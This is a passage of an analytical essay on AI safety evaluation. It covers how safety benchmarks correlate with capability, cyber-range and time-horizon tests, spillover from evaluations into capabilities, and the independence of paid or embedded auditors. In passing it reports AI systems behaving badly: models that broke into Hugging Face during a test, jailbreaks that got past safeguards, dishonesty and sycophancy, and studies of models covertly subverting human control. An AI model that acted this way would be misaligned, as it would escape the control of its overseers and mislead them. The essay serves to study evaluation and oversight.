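Finally, Ren and colleagues gave the same models a safety test, arranged the scoring so that higher meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between capability and safety. This measure uses only the order of the models:

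ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1 to 5, from least to most capable, and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80% in the style Ren and colleagues use. The correlation can range from 1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

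Five models are too few to prove much. They can be ranked by safety in 120 ways, and 8 of those rankings give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a correlation that high would occur by chance about once in 15 tries.

The published results describe chat models available in 2024:

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very able AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
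| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Users' preferences between two models' answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
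| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues counted any correlation under 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By this standard, about half of the safety tests largely measured general ability. The −87.5% correlation also counts as low under this rule, but it is a strong relationship, since more able models knew more that could help somebody make a weapon.

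A small change in how a safety test is scored can greatly change how strongly its results correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The Brier score, which penalises both inaccurate answers and misplaced confidence, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test. A measure that isolates misplaced confidence had a correlation of only 20.1%. They concluded that researchers cannot work out by argument alone which safety properties will improve with capability, and should measure the correlation for every new test.

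### What a correlation can and cannot show

These numbers don't measure the effect of research. In the five-model example, suppose a safety team invents a method that adds 20 points to every model's safety score without changing capability. This is what Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for, but the models' ranks don't change, so the correlation is still 0.8. It would also stay at 0.8 if a method improved every model's capability equally.

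The correlation may not show that capability improves safety. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that companies may have given them more safety training. The commenter added that anyone could lower a correlation by choosing models with particular safety measures. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't establish causes and depend on the models and tests chosen, but defended them as a starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist as models improve.

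That defence makes the correlation more useful for judging redundancy than spillover. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, research on it will soon matter less. In the formula for the value of outside research, a high correlation therefore suggests a small *H*, the number of months for which the work matters. But it doesn't show that the work speeds up AI.

Later studies have made the correlations look less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. On the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model identified correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge. On 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. Scoring the same 20 models on harmless and unsafe records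 together gave a correlation of 0.71. A researcher could therefore have reported either a strong link or almost none, depending on the number of models and the scoring rule.

Differences between companies can also produce a misleading correlation between capability and safety. Wang and colleagues looked separately at six companies with at least four models each. Within a company, capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaks averaged −0.14, and its correlation with resisting jailbreaks averaged 0.26. These averages are rough because there were so few models from each company. Models from different companies often differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar.

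*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test concerned with human rights in everyday life, also found that some more capable models were only slightly better at avoiding harm, or slightly worse. Among the 15 models it compared, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Two of Google's Gemini models beat a smaller one by about 0.6 points on capability but by only 0.11 and 0.05 on avoiding harm.

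The largest follow-up supports part of the 2024 result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 of the tests for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to each other, though the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The team found similar patterns when it analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

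When the team scored BBQ, a widely used test of bias, by accuracy, its results were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might name the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues also found that tests could agree because of their format. Tests that used another language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when they covered different subjects. The team found that safety tests with the same stated subject often disagreed, and suggested that many safety concepts have several dimensions. A correlation with "safety" therefore means little unless the researcher says which test and scoring method produced it.

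Better test design can separate safety from ability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a model a factual question neutrally to establish what it believed, then put it in a situation that gave it a reason to lie. A model that believed something false could still be honest. Across 27 models, the correlation with the computing power used in training was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, which did not count a case as a lie if the model had no consistent belief, so a weak model that knew little had fewer chances to lie.

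More capable models can also be less safe because they can help with more harmful tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which a safety test may rate below the much older GPT-2 because GPT-2 was not capable enough to help design a weapon.

### Evidence for each channel

To show that a technique improves models in general, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with the same computing power, one with the technique and one without, and test both on tasks unrelated to the technique's safety purpose. Huang and colleagues came close to this by testing a model before and after safety training. Even a clear gain would count as spillover only if companies used the technique on their leading models and would not soon have found an equivalent anyway. An effect seen in a small model may also vanish in a leading one.

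When a test becomes a target, it affects what companies report and train on. Ren and colleagues (2024) argued that popular tests steer effort and funding, but did not measure by how much. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, which shows that a published test can become standard, though not that anyone trains on it. Researchers could publish only half of a new test's tasks and track scores on both halves. If scores jumped only on the published half, models would have learned those tasks without gaining the wider skill. A jump on both halves, beyond the earlier trend and soon after companies began training on such tasks, would be better evidence of spillover.

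When developers reuse a measurement in training, it should be compared with the next best training signal. Prasad and colleagues could have used a larger model with web search, which checked claims directly and labeled the examples used to train their probes. Rewarding a correction with the probes was about 90 times cheaper. The probes' contribution is therefore what a developer gains from cheaper training, which could be large for a company that would otherwise not have done the training. About 10 percentage points of the 58% reduction in hallucinations came from training, which made the model less prone to hallucinate. The other 48 came from the model correcting its claims while the probes were running.

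When a safeguard allows a company to deploy a model, measuring the speedup requires the company's internal records of what it would have released without the safeguard, and when. For Fable 5, the spillover depends on how much longer Anthropic would have waited without the safeguards. The roughly two months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable 5 don't measure this, because they are the delay that actually occurred. Outside researchers are responsible only for the share of the spillover that came from their work. Earlier release is also different from earlier capability, since Mythos already existed in April. To show that earlier release sped up capabilities, researchers would need to show that the revenue, customers' use of the model or rivals' responses led to later models being developed sooner.

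Safety findings can also delay deployment. Soon after the June release, a jailbreak prompted the United States to impose export controls, and Anthropic's customers lost access. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that the models had returned and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The discovery of the jailbreak apparently caused the interruption, and the fix probably helped end it. A measure of spillover that counts the fix should also subtract the delay.

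Investment is the hardest channel to measure because many things influence investors at once, as the dispute over ChatGPT showed. Useful evidence would include dated records of why investors committed money, and comparisons with similar companies that the published result did not mention. A warning can also frighten people. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's statements about Mythos caused panic among executives and officials. Estimates should exclude money that would otherwise have gone to another AI company. If a safety report leads investors to put $500 million into one developer, but $400 million of it would otherwise have gone to a rival, the report has added only $100 million to the industry's budget.

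## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators can't test a dangerous capability by letting a model cause real harm, so they use proxy tasks. Choosing these tasks is much of the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, first tested hacking ability with public puzzles that each require an isolated skill. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring defenders do. The institute moved to custom cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack in many stages.

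METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worries most that AI will take over AI research and speed it up until companies can no longer check whether new systems are safe. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein said this is why it tests models on software engineering and machine learning research. The interviewer objected that if AI needs five skills to improve itself, having four is very different from having all five, and METR's tasks might cover only some of them. Rein thought the concern legitimate, but hoped that a varied set of tasks would also predict skills it didn't directly measure.

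The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give, since an attacker would try to do the same. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test without it, in which Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, asked 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, then closed the gap, so the original ranking had overstated how far behind the other models were. A failure therefore shows only that a model didn't do a task with the help it had.

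Evaluators can interpret a model's score by comparing it with human performance. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators can also measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 users matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

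Finally, someone has to choose the score at which a decision should change. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The rating affects which safeguards a model needs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. It also reports that, in tests with jailbreaks, training raised the share of forbidden cyber requests the model refused to 91.5%, from 59% for its predecessor.

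### The UK institute's test of two OpenAI models

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security than earlier ones and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

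*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The 12 successes leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds under these conditions, but it may not always do so. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

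When two models pass every attempt, an evaluation can compare them only by time and cost. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was nearly three times as fast at about 40% of the cost.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system to respond to the intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. However, Zorz reports AISI's view that better supporting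 software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

OpenAI learned fairly little from the result, which supported the "Critical" rating the company had given GPT-6.2 Astra at the launch two weeks earlier. The result was more useful to people outside the company. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences, and it could rely on a government institute's finding instead of the word of a company with a product to sell.

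AISI also seems to have taught OpenAI little about building better agents. The models received only the objective, then formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute's bigger problem is how quickly its tests stop being useful. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. In the formula for the value of outside research, *H*, the number of months for which a test matters, may now be little more than the number of months needed to build it.

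### Christiano's case for sharing results

Paul Christiano, who defended RLHF in early 2023, defended evaluations in a similar way later that year in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He was writing about ARC Evals, a project he had helped to start and which later became METR. Many people who worried about AI takeover thought ARC Evals should keep its findings quiet. Christiano wanted it to share more, including its tasks, its results and even small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

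He argued that companies which underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to what AI can do. Published results could speed up AI by attracting investment or giving researchers better ideas, but he expected both effects to be limited. The people pushing hardest for progress already knew the models well and were running short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would achieve less and less. People outside the field had more to learn. He guessed that better understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent, and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

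Part of the argument is about when the acceleration happens. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He also thought a day was worth about twice as much once AI had become very powerful, since there would be more to study and governments would be attentive. On these figures, the loss and gain cancel out. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible for the later slowdown, so the net effect could range from losing a full day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 days.

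Christiano also worried little about speeding up agents because he thought they were unusually safe. The agents of 2023 were programs that called a language model repeatedly, and a person could read and judge each step. He expected them to become about as useful as people before they showed any serious tendency to exploit flaws in how they were scored. Later developments have badly weakened this part of his case. Companies now train models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The rest of his case doesn't depend on agents being safe.

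Christiano's account of how chain-of-thought prompting spread also conflicts with Conjecture's, in which only a small circle knew of it for years. He says people discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it internally before training the model. He thought it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. If he is right, an evaluator who publishes such a technique speeds up its spread less than Conjecture would expect.

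### The dispute over METR's time horizon

METR's best-known result tests these arguments more severely than any cyber range. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of this kind to the model's results:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>]

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the model completes half of the four-hour tasks and 80% of the one-hour tasks.

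METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt many of the tasks. Rein guessed that this cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly a few hundred thousand. The measurements are still rough. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The figure applies mostly to software and research. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and use a computer. The long-run trend was more certain, and the horizon doubled every six to seven months.

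Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design isn't good enough to justify its influence. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay published in June by someone who had built one of METR's tasks, objects to the influence itself. Its main evidence is that Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, presented the trend in January 2026 as the one exponential curve to bet on, and used it to predict that agents would be able to reliably do a day's expert work by 2028. The essay compares the trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore called it a kind of "self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies invested enough to keep up with it. The author thinks METR's graph is becoming self-fulfilling in the same way, even if no company trains on METR's tasks.

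The author also argues that the graph mostly helps companies and investors, because ordinary people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of its abilities. The author concedes that governments may be using the information well, and exempts most of METR's other work from the criticism. A test of how easily people can monitor a model, for example, pushes developers towards models that are easier to monitor.

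A METR researcher, speaking personally, has argued instead that the public learns more from the graph than AI companies do, because the companies already aim to build systems that improve themselves, while the public doesn't know that this might be possible within years. If the graph mainly drove investment, the researcher would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models work longer unaided, business customers to choose models by time horizon, and company plans to name horizons as targets. The researcher saw none of this. An employee of an AI company agreed that it cared about long tasks and about automating its own research, but said METR's benchmark had not influenced this. Both have a stake in the question, though outsiders could check some of their claims against companies' plans and contracts.

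The dates give some support to each side. METR published the graph in March 2025, so publication cannot have caused the trend up to then. Over the next nine months, horizons grew about sixfold, whereas the earlier trend would have produced two- to threefold growth. Faster growth after publication fits the essay's argument, but companies had begun training models by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before March 2025, which would explain the faster growth at least as well. The measured growth may also be wrong, since most of METR's longest tasks had only estimated human completion times.

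The comparison with Moore's law is weakest on planning, which matters most. Moore's law helped chip companies and their suppliers plan the next generation of equipment together. A time horizon doesn't help AI developers in this way, because it doesn't indicate which chips, data or training methods would achieve the next doubling. The essay shows that investors used the graph to justify bets on AI, but not that they would otherwise have invested less or put the money outside the industry. METR has tried to limit racing between companies by keeping many tasks private, publishing no leaderboard and not colouring the points on its graph by company.

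### When tests become training material

Evaluators may give developers practical techniques as well as trends. Delaney and colleagues observed that testers often make a model better at the tested task, by training it further or building software around it, and that this could teach developers how to make AI more capable in general. Their example was METR's work on whether models could copy themselves and operate without people, which they thought might help anyone trying to build better agents. They didn't measure the effect. It was probably larger when agents were mainly a hobbyist interest than it is now, when companies sell them and have good reason to study elicitation themselves. Booz Allen's harness greatly changed the ranking, but it was also cheap, so a company could probably have built one without seeing Booz Allen's.

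The tasks themselves may be more useful. According to METR's note on limitations, any task a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of its tasks, and that the ones that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours were mostly hacking puzzles and machine learning problems. A company could write similar exercises or order them from a supplier. The piece doesn't accuse anyone of doing so to improve a METR score. OpenAI had openly said it was training its coding models in these skills, probably for reasons other than its METR score.

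In clearer cases, money and people have moved between testing and training. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time OpenAI announced high scores for its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and Epoch kept some problems back as a check. In April 2025 three former Epoch researchers founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments for AI agents. Both cases show that the skills needed to build good tests have a commercial use in training, though neither proves that an evaluation made a model more capable, and FrontierMath measures mathematical skill rather than danger. Funders of new tests can reasonably ask who will see the tasks and whether the staff may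 sell similar ones.

### Which tests tempt developers, and who runs them

Whether the spillover objection applies to a test depends heavily on what the test measures. The judgements in the last column of this table assume that developers obtain the tasks or close imitations of them.

| What the test measures | Who runs such tests | Temptation to train for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to help with biological or chemical weapons | AI companies, AISI | Low, because few customers want this help and companies train models to refuse it |
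| Hacking | AI companies, AISI, Irregular | Moderate, because the same skills find flaws that a defender can repair |
| Copying itself to other computers | AISI, METR | Low for copying, higher for the planning and computer skills it requires |
| AI research with checkable results | AI companies, METR, AISI in simplified form | High, because companies want AI to do their research |
| Research judgement | METR | High, but training is hard because people have to grade the answers |

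Hacking evaluations are the hardest to classify. Irregular, an outside evaluator of AI security, describes tests on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category. A company that sells AI to software developers would want this improvement, because developers have to find a flaw before they can fix it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and autonomy rather than from deliberate training. If so, publishing another hacking test would add little to what companies are already doing. OpenAI has declared an interest in these skills, which suggests that the by-product explanation is incomplete, but AISI's tests didn't prompt that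 interest.

Tests of a model's ability to do AI research are the ones companies are most tempted to use to improve their models, because they measure something companies are trying to maximise. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested it under an unpaid agreement and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic could use a similar task to improve its models, but a company automating its own research already has plenty of them, so the outside test is mostly useful for showing other people how far the company has got.

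Tests of judgement are scarce and carry little risk of advancing capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because experts have to judge each attempt, developers can't easily turn such tasks into a training signal, but the expense also discourages anyone from running them at scale.

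Companies test for the main hazards, and AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology. Philanthropic funding for another quiz on dangerous knowledge would probably add little. There are fewer tests that require access to a company's finished product or a great deal of human labour. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* gives an example of limited access. AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked generally against GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

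The other tests are limited by the human labour they require. AISI didn't measure how much the models in Zero Energy could help a human attacker, and nobody defended the network while the models attacked it. As of January 2026, METR had no tasks in which a model works back and forth with a person, although most projects that last months require this. METR also couldn't tell which tasks a model completes 99% of the time, a level of reliability that matters when a single failure would expose an attacker or ruin a long project. Measuring this would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each task length, and METR's original study had about 170 in total.

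## Who pays for independent evaluation

Since the autumn of 2026, AI companies have been much more willing to bring in outside testers. Whether charities and governments should still pay for evaluation depends on how many tests the companies are getting, how varied the tests are, and how independent they are. Independence is the hardest of these to measure. An evaluation is independent if the public would have received it in the same form had the findings been bad for the company. That depends on who picks the evaluator, who pays, and who decides what the evaluator may see and what it may publish.

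There is a simple argument that markets will produce many evaluations, but not independent ones. A company about to sell a model to banks wants to know whether the model leaks data, and its own staff or a hired firm can find out. Independence mostly helps people outside the company, who have to decide whether to believe the result. The company benefits too, since a bank may pay more for a model if it trusts the tester. But the bank can easily see that a separate organisation signed the report, and can't easily see whether that organisation was free to publish a damaging one. Companies are therefore likely to pay for the parts of independence that buyers can see and hold back on the rest.

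OpenAI's earlier practice roughly fits this prediction. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. The contract extracts published with it require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said it reported outside findings in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, "where possible and relevant".

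The paid work still had some influence. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do with them. It changed the method in response to their comments and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

### The conflict of interest

The choice of evaluator can change the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose half of evaluators would report a certain flaw 90% of the time, and the other half, who search less thoroughly, would report it 40% of the time. Somebody who picks an evaluator at random will hear about the flaw 65% of the time. A company that knows which evaluators are less thorough can reduce this to 40% by hiring one of them.

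Paying the tester adds a second problem. Let *q* be the extra chance that an evaluator loses the company's future business by reporting a flaw, and *F* the profit from that business. Let *c* be the chance that somebody exposes a false clean report, and *R* the cost to the evaluator when that happens. Honesty is then the more profitable choice if

*cR* > *qF*

If *F* is $2 million and *q* is 0.3, reporting the flaw costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. If *R* is $5 million and the chance of exposure is 5%, hiding the flaw costs $250,000 on average, so the evaluator loses less by hiding it. This would reverse if the chance of exposure rose above 12%, or if the company no longer chose the evaluator, which would make *q* zero.

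Few evaluators would make this calculation, and many people in the field entered it because they worry about AI, but the incentives still affect which evaluators stay in business. They also apply to evaluators who refuse payment. A nonprofit needs a company's permission to study its unreleased models, so *F* can include future access as well as money.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, which were randomly assigned to stay in the old system or leave it.

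The experiment assigned auditors at random to the 233 plants in the new system and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under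 the new one, which suggests that the main problem was the incentives and not a few dishonest firms.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also relied on conditions that AI evaluation mostly lacks. The plants had to accept an audit, a regulator could punish them, and a second technician could repeat a reading with the same kind of instrument. AI evaluation has no agreed limit for how deceptive a model may be, and two competent teams could investigate the same model for months and disagree. Gujarat also had plenty of audit firms. Random assignment would be awkward in a field where only a handful of organisations can do the hardest work and several have already worked with the company being evaluated. A central pool of money and a second team to check some of the results would be easier to copy.

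### The autumn rush to hire auditors

Demand for outside scrutiny rose sharply after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent but work inside an AI company with access to its internal models, data and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12.

One argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a model just before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before customers get it. The danger also depends on things a model test doesn't cover, such as whether the company monitors every internal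 use. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, would get more work from embedding, but its argument is still sound.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. The companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

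Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that a model misleads its users, who would want to know at once.

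On September 29, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to a voluntary accord. He called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said participants expected to review risks internally and bring in external auditors. It was unclear how anyone would enforce this.

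The accord had no deadlines until early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, then agreed to the following dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
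| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

These commitments are still voluntary, and they include no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet started work. Each company also hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

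The accord makes it more redundant for outside funders to pay for a basic audit of these six companies. It has much less effect on the case for funding an audit that a company could neither choose nor stop, since nobody has promised one.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI has given the most detail about its arrangements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on November 16, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans for each at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

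| Assessor | Subject | Planned access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from different stages of the run, with transcripts and monitoring records |
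| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software |

METR will set its own priorities within the run and the access agreed. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Capability spillover also seems most likely from Goodfire's work, since it includes debugging training runs, which can help a company train better models as well as safer ones.

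Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

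Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives fail to settle. The second restriction leaves a serious gap, because one of the best reasons for embedding evaluators is to learn about models before their release, and the public and other companies won't get that information.

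Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

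Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo must find the records or ask the company to confirm it before publishing that. If the company declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They let readers know that some evidence is missing, even though readers can't see it. The contract extracts from 2025 did not guarantee that readers would be told about such gaps.

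### Whether this counts as employee-like access

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, a rule that could discourage the employees with the most damaging things to report.

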